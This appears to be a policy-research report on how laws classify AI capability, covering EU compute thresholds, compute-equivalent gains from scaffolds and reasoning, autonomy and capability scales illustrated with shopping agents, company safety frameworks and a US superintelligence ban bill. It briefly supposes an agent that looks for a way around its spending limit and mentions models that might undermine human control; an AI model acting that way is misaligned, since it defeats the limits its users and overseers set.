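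Developers can partly allow for gains they haven't seen. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best available enhancements, treating the result as a lower bound, and leaving a safety buffer. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded only 10% of the time. According to Goemans and colleagues, developers increasingly ask what a person with given resources could get from a model in a given time, because finding a model's absolute limit has become too hard. They think inference gains are the easiest to forecast, since researchers have begun to find regular trends in them. Scaffolds are less predictable, and a developer can hardly estimate the effect of secret data.

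### Why compute thresholds mostly follow pre-training

Most of these gains add little or nothing to training compute, so a compute threshold misses them. Legislators still had good reasons to choose one. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, more pre-training at the time reliably reduced a model's prediction errors, fewer errors roughly meant more useful abilities, and only a few companies could afford enough chips. A regulator who tracked chips and energy could tell who was about to build a more capable model and leave everyone else alone.

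The EU AI Act's threshold applies to cumulative training compute, not just pre-training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before deployment. Counting these made little difference for years because, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers of most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The Act doesn't count computation after release. *Beyond Training* finds the same gap in the US reporting rule of 10^26 FLOP, since revoked, and in the UK's voluntary code.

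Reasoning models then weakened the link between training compute and capability. In Epoch AI's example, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With techniques that appeared around September 2024, the developer could get the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training, while still spending $2 million on post-training. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. An official who ranked the two models by training compute would probably have put GPT-4.5 first. Kourabi and Patel (2026) say in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o.

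OpenAI's leading models probably exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP anyway, so the problem is more serious for models near the threshold. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese reasoning model, uses 37 billion parameters for each text fragment, and its developer pre-trained it on about 15 trillion fragments. Six times the product of these numbers is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold. An estimate in the forum discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* is similar.

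A model below the threshold can still come under the extra duties. The law's current text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, also covers models that show high-impact capabilities in benchmarks or other evaluations, and lets the Commission designate models. But someone first has to decide which models to examine. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, particularly if many more companies start to produce leading models.

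The threshold may also regain some of its value. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. In September 2025 it argued that this growth couldn't last much more than a year, because post-training would soon take up much of the total compute budget. It expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. Because the EU counts post-training, a developer that uses as much compute for post-training as for pre-training doubles its official total. That total still wouldn't reflect gains from scaffolds and longer reasoning.

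### The case for a threshold as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats the threshold as an initial filter, a much easier task than identifying every dangerous model. The compute figure is available before there is a model to test, and most companies can see immediately that they are far below the limit and avoid the cost of an evaluation. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a useful threshold has to be a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. The European Commission seems to agree. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes it as calling training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", though still the most appropriate approach for now.

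Training compute is hard to measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that regulators rely on figures from the companies and have no independent technical way to check them. The definition can also be unclear. For example, Epoch AI asks whether the total for a small model trained on data generated by a large one should include the compute used to train the large model.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated in two opposite ways. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and many of them will presumably do familiar things. Meanwhile, the compute needed to match an existing level of capability keeps falling, by about 60-fold a year according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. At that rate, an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP would take about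 1.7 × 10^23 a year later. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of routine models above it but increase the number of capable models below it.

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that experts and EU governments had urged an update by April 2026, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

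### Compute-equivalent gain

To estimate how much a threshold misses, an official needs to express other gains in the same unit as training compute. Davidson and colleagues do this with the compute-equivalent gain. They measure how well a model with training compute C performs with an enhancement, then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to perform equally well. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

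Davidson and colleagues base their estimates on other researchers' published results. Toolformer, for instance, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several tests. They estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from tools was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Most of the enhancements they studied were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

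| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
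| Picking the best of 100 answers with a second model | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | 1 |

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, 60% of the EU threshold, and adds an enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5. On tasks where the enhancement helps, the product performs like a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold. If the enhancement requires fine-tuning at 1% of the original compute, the official total rises to only 6.06 × 10^24. If it is a scaffold, the total doesn't change. More generally, a gain of g lets any model with training compute between 10^25/g and 10^25 perform like one above the threshold on those tasks. For g = 5, that range starts at 2 × 10^24. Another company that adds the enhancement will rarely take on a provider's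 duties, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* applies them only to modifications that use more than a third of the original compute.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the same method to newer systems. It fits a curve relating training compute to test scores for a family of models, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model. On difficult science questions, o1's gain over GPT-4o was equivalent to about 9 times as much training compute. For Anthropic's Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The extra training probably took less than 20% of the original compute. The company with the 6 × 10^24 FLOP model could therefore turn it into a reasoning model, report at most 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and match an ordinary model trained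 with about 6 × 10^25 FLOP on tests like these.

Epoch AI compared a Claude model with its long reasoning switched on and off, and attributes roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer reasoning. The two parts multiply, so a tenfold gain would mean about threefold from each. The EU total includes the compute for this training, which is small, but leaves out the compute for longer reasoning.

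These numbers are much rougher than they look. The gain depends heavily on the test. The methods that made GPT-3 follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 by human ratings, but none on many standard language tasks. Researchers may choose tests on which their own technique does well. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining enhancements brings diminishing returns, so a company that uses several can't simply multiply their gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of training compute, because some improvements help large models more than small ones. A gain of 5 on a small research model may be 2 or 20 on a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

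### How far the base model sets the limit

This matters less if the base model still limits what a scaffold or extra inference compute can achieve. Goemans and colleagues raise this objection themselves and acknowledge that Big Sleep and other well-known agents used models at or near the frontier. If scaffolds need a leading model to do anything dangerous, a regulator can concentrate on the few companies that train such models.

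Some experiments support the objection. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes small models that learned from records of human games and then from worked solutions to puzzles. Among models of the same size, those with stronger pre-training remained ahead after the second stage. However, the largest pre-training run used 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/100,000 of the EU threshold. Davidson and colleagues also report that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools.

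But a good scaffold can make an older model outperform its successor. With LATS, a scaffold that searches through many possible solutions, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with basic prompting on a programming test, although GPT-4 had about ten times as much training compute. GPT-4 would presumably have won with the same scaffold. The evidence is consistent with the view that the base model largely determines which system performs best when all have the same enhancements, but that an enhancement can still raise a weaker model to a level of capability that worries a regulator.

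Goemans and colleagues give a similar reply. They accept that the most capable systems may still depend on the best models, but argue that non-model gains raise the level everyone else can reach, so more people can cause serious harm. They would keep model-level governance and add to it, for example with rules for whole companies.

Their reply is convincing for harms that take a fixed level of skill to cause, such as breaking into a hospital's network, because the existence of a stronger model elsewhere doesn't help the hospital. The reply is less convincing where defenders can use the stronger model to find and fix the same flaws first. Testing and controlling the leading models would then remain a regulator's most useful option, at least while defenders act quickly enough.

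### A new type, or only an uncounted gain

The source of a gain doesn't determine whether it is a new capability type. A developer can improve an AI mathematics tutor without more training compute by prompting the model to reason step by step, but regulators probably don't need to impose new duties as a result. Although a larger pre-training run is the most familiar source of gains, it might give a model enough biological knowledge to undermine a rule that relies on such knowledge being scarce.

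Most of the gain from reasoning models looks incremental by this standard. If more pre-training could have produced the same scores, the threshold has undercounted a familiar kind of improvement. Evaluators do need to report how much inference compute a reasoning model used, because its score means little otherwise. That seems to justify revising the test procedure, but not necessarily creating a new legal category.

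Agents are different because the compute-equivalent gain can't always be measured for them. Davidson and colleagues say it is not meaningful when an enhancement lets a model do something no raw model could do, such as execute code or browse the web. No amount of pre-training lets a chatbot without a payment account buy a ticket, so there is no C′ to estimate. An official could treat a missing C′ as a warning that the product may be of a new type. But a chatbot that can look up today's weather would also lack a C′, so someone would still have to check whether the new access undermines an assumption in the rules. Checking for a missing C′ could also miss an existing agent that becomes so reliable that people stop supervising it.

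Finding the source of a capability gain tells an official whom to ask. The developer of the model in the flight-booking agent can report the model's training compute and test results, but may not know that another company has connected it to customers' payment accounts. The official has to ask that company about spending limits and stolen card details.

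## Choosing categories for capabilities

An official who knows what changed in a product and who changed it still needs a category for the change. A duty that applies to "highly autonomous agents" or "models with dangerous cyber capabilities" works only if somebody can decide which products fit the description. Researchers, companies and legislators have proposed many classification schemes, which often put the same product in very different categories.

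Few of these schemes were originally written for legislation. LawAI distinguishes between defining AI to build it, to study its effects and to regulate it. A scale that helps a laboratory describe its progress can have vague boundaries without much harm, but the boundaries in a statute determine who has a legal duty. Courts in many jurisdictions also read a term by its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what specialists meant.

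Four questions help to show whether a scheme could support a rule:

- Can someone observe the category before release? If not, the rule can only respond to harm.
- Would two assessors agree? If they wouldn't, companies will look for the more generous one.
- Does each level trigger a different duty? If two levels lead to the same treatment, the line between them only creates disputes.
- Is there room for a type of AI that nobody has seen yet?

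OpenAI's Dots are a good test of the schemes. These personal agents launched in September 2026 and opened to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026), they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and can do so proactively. Suppose that Ana and Ben use the same software, but Ana tells her Dot to ask before every purchase, while Ben tells his to keep the kitchen stocked and not to bother him.

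### Scales based on human ability

The best-known scheme, set out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), compares AI with people. It has five levels of performance on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "Expert" system at least the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system ("Virtuoso" in earlier versions of the paper) at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

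The scheme also separates narrow systems from general ones. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is superhuman but narrow. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as general but only Emerging, because it was competent at writing short essays and simple code but much worse at most other tasks.

A general system is assigned a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. The paper doesn't specify which tasks count or how many a system must pass, and it proposes no benchmark. If Dots run on one of OpenAI's latest models, two assessors could apply the definition correctly and choose different levels. One could cite GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 to support a high level, and the other could cite the same model's failure in Hong's test of real office work to support a lower one.

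Google DeepMind researchers have since tried to make the measurement more exact. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. An evaluator would give the same unpublished tasks to the AI system and to a large sample of people, then report the share of people the system beats on each faculty. Some faculties still lack good tests, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

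The comparison group has changed too. The older levels compare a system only with people who have the skill in question, whereas Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. A system that writes contracts better than 80% of the adults in that sample may still write them worse than most lawyers. A law that required extra tests "above the 50th percentile" would cover different products depending on which comparison group it used.

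The OECD's *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) is aimed more directly at governments. It has nine scales: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each runs from level 1 to level 5, which is roughly equivalent to human ability, and the OECD placed the leading systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3. Dots would get several ratings for language and reasoning and a negligible one for manipulation. Such ratings could help an education ministry decide what to teach. They are less useful for consumer protection, because Dots would get the same ratings if OpenAI removed their access to payment accounts.

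Burnell and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They acknowledge that, oddly, a model then seems to become more intelligent when someone gives it a better scaffold, as a person might with a calculator. That matters to a theory of intelligence, but for a regulator, testing the whole system is mostly an advantage because customers never use the bare model. But the test would measure how well a Dot shops, not how much money it can spend.

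Scales of ability are also a poor basis for setting duties. Morris and colleagues attach example risks to their levels, and some of those risks fall as ability rises. An Expert system might displace more workers than a Competent one but make fewer mistakes. If a rule added duties at each level, the systems that make the fewest mistakes would face the strictest checks for them.

### Scales of autonomy

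Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, measure how far the designer meant an agent to operate without its user. They treat this as a decision separate from capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on simple work. They name their five levels after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What this could mean for a week's groceries |
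|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and shops, and the agent compares prices on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both work on the order, and the user can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and fills the basket, but asks about preferences along the way |
| L4 | Approver | The agent does everything, and stops only for a password or for approval of the payment |
| L5 | Observer | The agent orders and pays, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

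Ana's Dot is at L4 for shopping. Ben's is close to L5 but doesn't qualify on a strict reading, because an L5 agent gives users no way to get involved except an emergency switch, and Ben can presumably still message his Dot. A company could therefore keep a product out of the top category by adding a chat box that nobody uses. For comparison, Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator, an earlier web-browsing agent, at L2.

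They also propose using the levels in governance. A government agency, nonprofit or company would issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent with evidence of how it behaves, and the certifier would run its own private tests. The certificate would cover one set of technical specifications and one operating environment. If the developer added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, it would have to renew the certificate, though minor updates could go through faster.

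Dots would be hard to certify this way because customers choose which accounts to connect. OpenAI might get a certificate for an agent with access to email and grocery accounts, and a customer might then connect a brokerage account. If that counts as a new tool, the certificate lapses only for customers who connect one. A certifier would probably have to approve classes of accounts in advance, so the certificate would depend on access as much as on autonomy.

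Assessors would also find it harder to agree on a level than the table suggests. To assign one, an evaluator would first run the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it reached a chosen success rate, T, it would be L5. Otherwise the evaluator would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until the agent reached T. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of purchases alone, 85% with approvals and 95% with advice as well. It is L5 if T is 60%, L4 if T is 80% and L3 if T is 90%. Two careful assessors who set T at 60% and 90% would disagree by two levels about the same agent.

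The procedure also conflicts with the definition. An agent that needs a lot of help to reach T gets a low autonomy level, even if its developer designed it to run unattended. A regulator would worry especially about such a product, because it acts alone and often fails.

Morris and colleagues also have an autonomy scale, and its level names are confusingly similar to those of Feng and colleagues. In the Morris scale, the AI is the "consultant" at level 2 and helps only when a person calls on it. In the Feng scale, the user is the consultant at L3, and the agent leads. "Collaborator" is level 3 in the Morris scale and L2 in the Feng scale. A statute that said "level 3 autonomy or above" without naming a scale would have at least two meanings.

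Dots raise another problem for the older scale. Its example for the top level, "AI as an Agent", is autonomous personal assistants, which it marks as "not yet unlocked" and predicts will become practical with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Companies now sell personal assistants that act by themselves, yet a great many people disagree that AGI has arrived. One could argue that Dots aren't fully autonomous and belong a level lower, where the AI drives the interaction and a person gives guidance, but that description fits Ana better than Ben. It seems more likely that companies were willing to sell autonomy earlier than the scale predicted, which supports putting autonomy and capability in separate categories.

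*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, shows how duties could depend on autonomy levels. It adopts the five user roles and calls for more rigorous controls at higher levels. It cites the standard levels of driving automation as evidence that such a scale can support regulation in a safety-critical field. The comparison is limited because assessors of a car only have to ask how much of the driving it does, whereas a Dot's level might vary by task, such as L5 for groceries, L4 for email and L2 for choosing a holiday.

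Numerical thresholds could reduce disagreement about how to classify a system. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines five levels, AAI-0 to AAI-4, by scores that an auditor can compute. AAI-1 requires, among other things, at least three tools and a success rate of at least 60% when conditions change slightly. To reach AAI-2, a system must improve itself for seven days in a row in at least one field and leave changes that an auditor can inspect. Dots, with a browser, email and payments, could qualify as AAI-1. An agent with only two tools would not, even if one of them gave it access to a customer's bank account. Auditors can therefore agree on a system's level, but that level has little to do with what can go wrong.

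### Profiles with several dimensions

One response is to rate systems on several dimensions rather than a single scale. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition of an agent and rate systems on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. They point out that people use "agent" for a system that calls a tool, one that pursues a goal over many steps, and one that adapts its behaviour, although each needs different tests.

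Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy runs from a system that can act only as its principal (the person or people it acts for) dictates, to one that performs all tasks without oversight.
- Efficacy is how much the agent can change its surroundings, combined with how consequential those surroundings are.
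- Goal complexity runs from no goal, through a single direct goal, to many subgoals that the agent must balance, and finally to goals that it sets for itself.
- Generality runs from a single task, such as one game, to everything people can do with their minds.

Their closest example to a Dot is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, which they rate 3 for autonomy, 3 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. A Waymo driverless car gets 4, 4, 4 and 2 on the same measures. Ana's Dot looks like the Claude example, since it does most of the work and relies on her for the important decisions. Ben's would get a 4 for autonomy.

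Assessors would probably disagree about efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated, mediated and physical environments. In a mediated environment, a person has to turn the agent's output into a real effect, and in a physical one, the agent handles objects itself. Neither describes an online purchase, because nobody has to carry out the order after Ben's Dot has paid, and the Dot never touches the groceries. An assessor who followed the Claude example would choose 3, but one who treated spent money as a direct and lasting effect on the world could choose 4, the same as the driverless car.

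The profile does show differences that a single number hides. The same model can have very different efficacy depending on its tools and surroundings, so connecting a payment account changes a Dot's profile. The dimensions also suggest different kinds of oversight. Occasional review may be enough for an agent with little autonomy, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Agents with complex goals need harder tests, because a person can't easily judge whether a long plan with many trade-offs is good.

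Turning this into law would be difficult. Four dimensions with six levels each allow 1,296 profiles, too many for a legislature to write separate duties for each. A law could instead attach each duty to a single dimension, such as requiring an override for every agent at autonomy level 4 or above. Some duties would also conflict with other interests, such as privacy. Continuous monitoring of Ben's Dot, for example, would require a person or other software to watch his email.

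Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when one agent becomes a different agent and when an assessor should revise its profile. They don't give a rule, but they see a case for regularly reassessing each deployment.

### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

The leading companies mostly choose the categories in their safety frameworks by whether a model could help cause a disaster, rather than by what the product is for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly strengthens existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open an unprecedented kind of route. High capability requires safeguards before deployment, and Critical capability also requires them during development.

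OpenAI tracks a capability area only if the possible harm is "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. This test is very similar to the distinction between incremental improvement and a new capability type, but it applies to the harm instead of the technology.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI research. The lower research threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and also covers models that might undermine human control.

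The companies don't agree on which categories to include. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own and left it to other policies. A Dot that writes to strangers on its owner's behalf might need a manipulation test under Google DeepMind's framework but not under OpenAI's.

Ana's and Ben's instructions make no difference here. The UK AI Security Institute says that its tests on the Zero Energy range support OpenAI's Critical rating in cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If Dots run on either model, that rating applies however many accounts a customer has connected. If Dots run on a much weaker model, they could still be able to empty someone's bank account even though they fall below every threshold.

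Feng and colleagues criticise thresholds that depend on whether a model completes a task autonomously. They imagine one agent that earns money on its own and another that needs a user to click "approve". A pass-or-fail test would rate the second as safer, although the risk is about the same if the user always clicks. Their criticism is fair, but it also applies to their own autonomy levels, since that click is most of the difference between L4 and L5.

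### Precursor traits in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill in September 2026 that would write a list of capabilities directly into law. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, it would also pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

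The ban would also cover systems short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, explains that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

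Under this bill, a Dot's legality would depend on abilities its owner may never use. Reason notes that the sponsors described today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research that builds smarter AI. By that description, a Dot that runs on such a model would be illegal even if it only bought groceries, while a Dot on a weaker model with the same access to Ben's money would be legal.

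Assessors would also disagree about how to interpret the wording. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason accepts that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. People could still disagree about how much of the research a system must do to count as automating it.

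Accounts of the bill define superintelligence differently. Cappelletti describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" it, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. Several years of products may match human ability without exceeding it. Including modifiable systems is sensible, since a new scaffold can change what a model does, but it makes the legality of one company's model depend on what another company might build around it.

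The sponsors could reasonably argue for a wide margin, with the threshold set early, because a ban that waits for clear proof of superintelligence would come too late. An early threshold still needs to be clear, particularly when the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Observable before release | Agreement between assessors | Different duty at each level | Room for an unseen type |
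|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI performance levels | Yes, once a benchmark exists | Low | No | Only through new test tasks or the superhuman level |
| OECD indicators | Yes | Moderate | No | Little |
| Five user roles | Mostly, though customers change the role later | Moderate for one task, low for a whole product | Not in the original scheme, but ARC adds stricter controls | Good for agents, poor for anything else |
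| Four-dimension profile | Partly, since access changes after release | Moderate, but lower for efficacy | Only in outline | Fair |
| Companies' capability thresholds | Yes, mainly through the developer's tests | Moderate | Yes | Only when a company adds an area |
| Precursor traits | Partly | Low | No, since one trait is enough for a ban | Wide, if the six traits are only examples |

These ratings are rough judgments, but they suggest a tradeoff between agreement and openness. Two auditors will usually agree about whether an agent has three tools, but that test will miss a dangerous agent that doesn't use tools in the expected way. The phrase "could lead to superintelligence" is vague enough to cover a system nobody has imagined, which also means nobody can be sure what it covers. A drafter can reduce this problem by using precise categories for penalties and vague ones only to start an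 inquiry, where a mistake does much less harm.

The schemes mostly describe what a system can do or what its user has allowed, but Burnell and colleagues point out that behaviour also depends on a system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Two agents could have identical profiles even if one stays within a spending limit and the other looks for a way around it. A regulator would find that difference only by watching how the agents behave, so propensities probably belong in the tests that a category triggers rather than in the category itself.

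### Autonomy, dangerous capability or use

The case for categories based on autonomy is that many protections depend on a person who acts or checks, and levels of autonomy describe how much of that person's role is left. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that without such levels, regulators may apply the same standard to very different agents, which burdens simple agents and leaves gaps in the rules for more independent ones. Regulators can also change how autonomous a product is. An agency can't order a company to make a model worse at finding software flaws without removing much of the model's value, but it can require the product to get approval before spending money.

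But a person in the loop may not provide any real oversight. Feng and colleagues worry that users at L4 will approve whatever the agent proposes, and Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over. Autonomy is also a poor measure of how much harm a system can do. An agent that runs all day with only a calculator is highly autonomous but nearly harmless. A chatbot that helps someone design a pathogen has almost no autonomy, but it is dangerous because of what the user can do with its help.

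Supporters of categories based on dangerous capability start from that last case. Some harms are so large or so hard to reverse that a rule has to apply before anyone uses the system, when nobody yet knows who the users will be. A capability threshold also still applies when the product's settings change, which matters because a criminal who steals the model won't keep the approval button. But these categories miss smaller harms, such as a duplicate order or a leaked email, which never come near a threshold for catastrophe. The developer's tests can also miss the non-model gains that Goemans and colleagues describe.

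The case for categories based on use is that harm comes from what a system does in a particular setting. Morris and colleagues accept that the interface, task and user substantially affect risk, and Burnell and colleagues write that cognitive tests can't replace tests of the actual work a system will do. Wang and colleagues argue that rules about use also carry over to new technology.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify by use, since a Dot might book a doctor's appointment, dispute a parking fine and buy a birthday present on the same day. A regulator can classify actions instead of products. Two assessors will nearly always agree on whether a Dot made a payment, and the bank has a record of it. But classifying actions doesn't help with a model that could disable a power grid, because the first recorded action may be the one that causes the disaster.

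Each approach seems best for a different duty, so a regulator probably shouldn't use one for everything. Dangerous capability is the best basis for tests and security before release, because it is the only one of the three that identifies a severe risk before anyone uses the system. Actions are the best basis for consumer protection. Autonomy works better as a way to adjust a duty than as a category, since it varies between customers and even between errands. Ana's and Ben's Dots would both have to follow the payment rules, but Ben's might have a lower spending limit or give him longer to cancel an order.

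The drawback is that a company has to track several categories at once, which is easier for OpenAI than for a start-up with five employees. But fewer duties depend on whether an updated Dot is still the same product. If OpenAI lets Dots sign rental contracts next year, the rules for signing contracts would apply from the first signature, even if everyone agreed that the update was otherwise routine.

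## Deciding in law whether a changed model is a new one

A law that puts duties on the developer of an AI model needs a rule for what happens when someone changes the model. The EU mostly looks at who made the change and how much training compute it took. California and New York look at whether the change was substantial, and largely leave developers to decide what counts as substantial.

### When a provider changes its own model

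The AI Act mentions that companies may turn an existing model into a new one, but it sets no test for when this has happened. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide the working rule. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities. Everything the provider later does to the model, or has someone do on its behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle, whether before or after release. A provider could teach the model to reason at length, or double its training compute, and it would legally still be the same model.

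The Commission reads "model" broadly because it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Companies constantly produce variants by compressing a model, merging the parameters of several versions or training a small model to imitate a large one.

The Commission had considered a stricter rule. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* describes how the April 2025 draft separated distinct new models from new versions. A distinct model needed its own documentation and, if it posed systemic risk, its own risk assessment, while a new version needed only an update to existing documents. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the final text applies the compute test for new models only to companies other than the original provider, so a provider's later work on its own model never creates a new one.

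The lifecycle rule mainly saves the provider from starting the paperwork again after a change. The provider must still keep the model's technical documentation up to date and apply its copyright policy to any new training data. For a systemic-risk model, it must also assess and reduce the risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

But the rule could give some newly released models a later deadline. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines apply that deadline to a model's entire lifecycle. If Kourabi and Patel are right that OpenAI built the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, then on a literal reading GPT-5 is a later stage of GPT-4o and gets the same deadline, even though OpenAI released it after the duties took effect. The Commission might well reject that reading. Its guidelines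 aren't binding and call for case-by-case assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### When another company changes the model

A different rule applies when another company, called a downstream modifier, alters the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

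The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. A fixed threshold would therefore treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. The Commission also argues that above one third, the original provider can't reasonably foresee how the modification will change the systemic risk, so somebody else should assess it. It concedes that few modifications may reach this level now and calls the test primarily forward-looking.

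Modifiers don't always know how much compute the original model took. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it either, a substitute applies:

- For a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The Commission uses 10^23 as its indicative minimum for calling a model general-purpose.

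The substitute is usually stricter than the real threshold, since most systemic-risk models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. A modifier therefore has good reason to find out how much compute the original model's training used, or at least make a defensible estimate.

The guidelines also clarify which compute to count. If a company has a model write 100 sample answers, keeps the best ten for training and doesn't publish the data, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a separate model that scores answers. When a company trains a small model to imitate a large one, it can leave out the compute that went into the large one. Its estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, in its best judgment.

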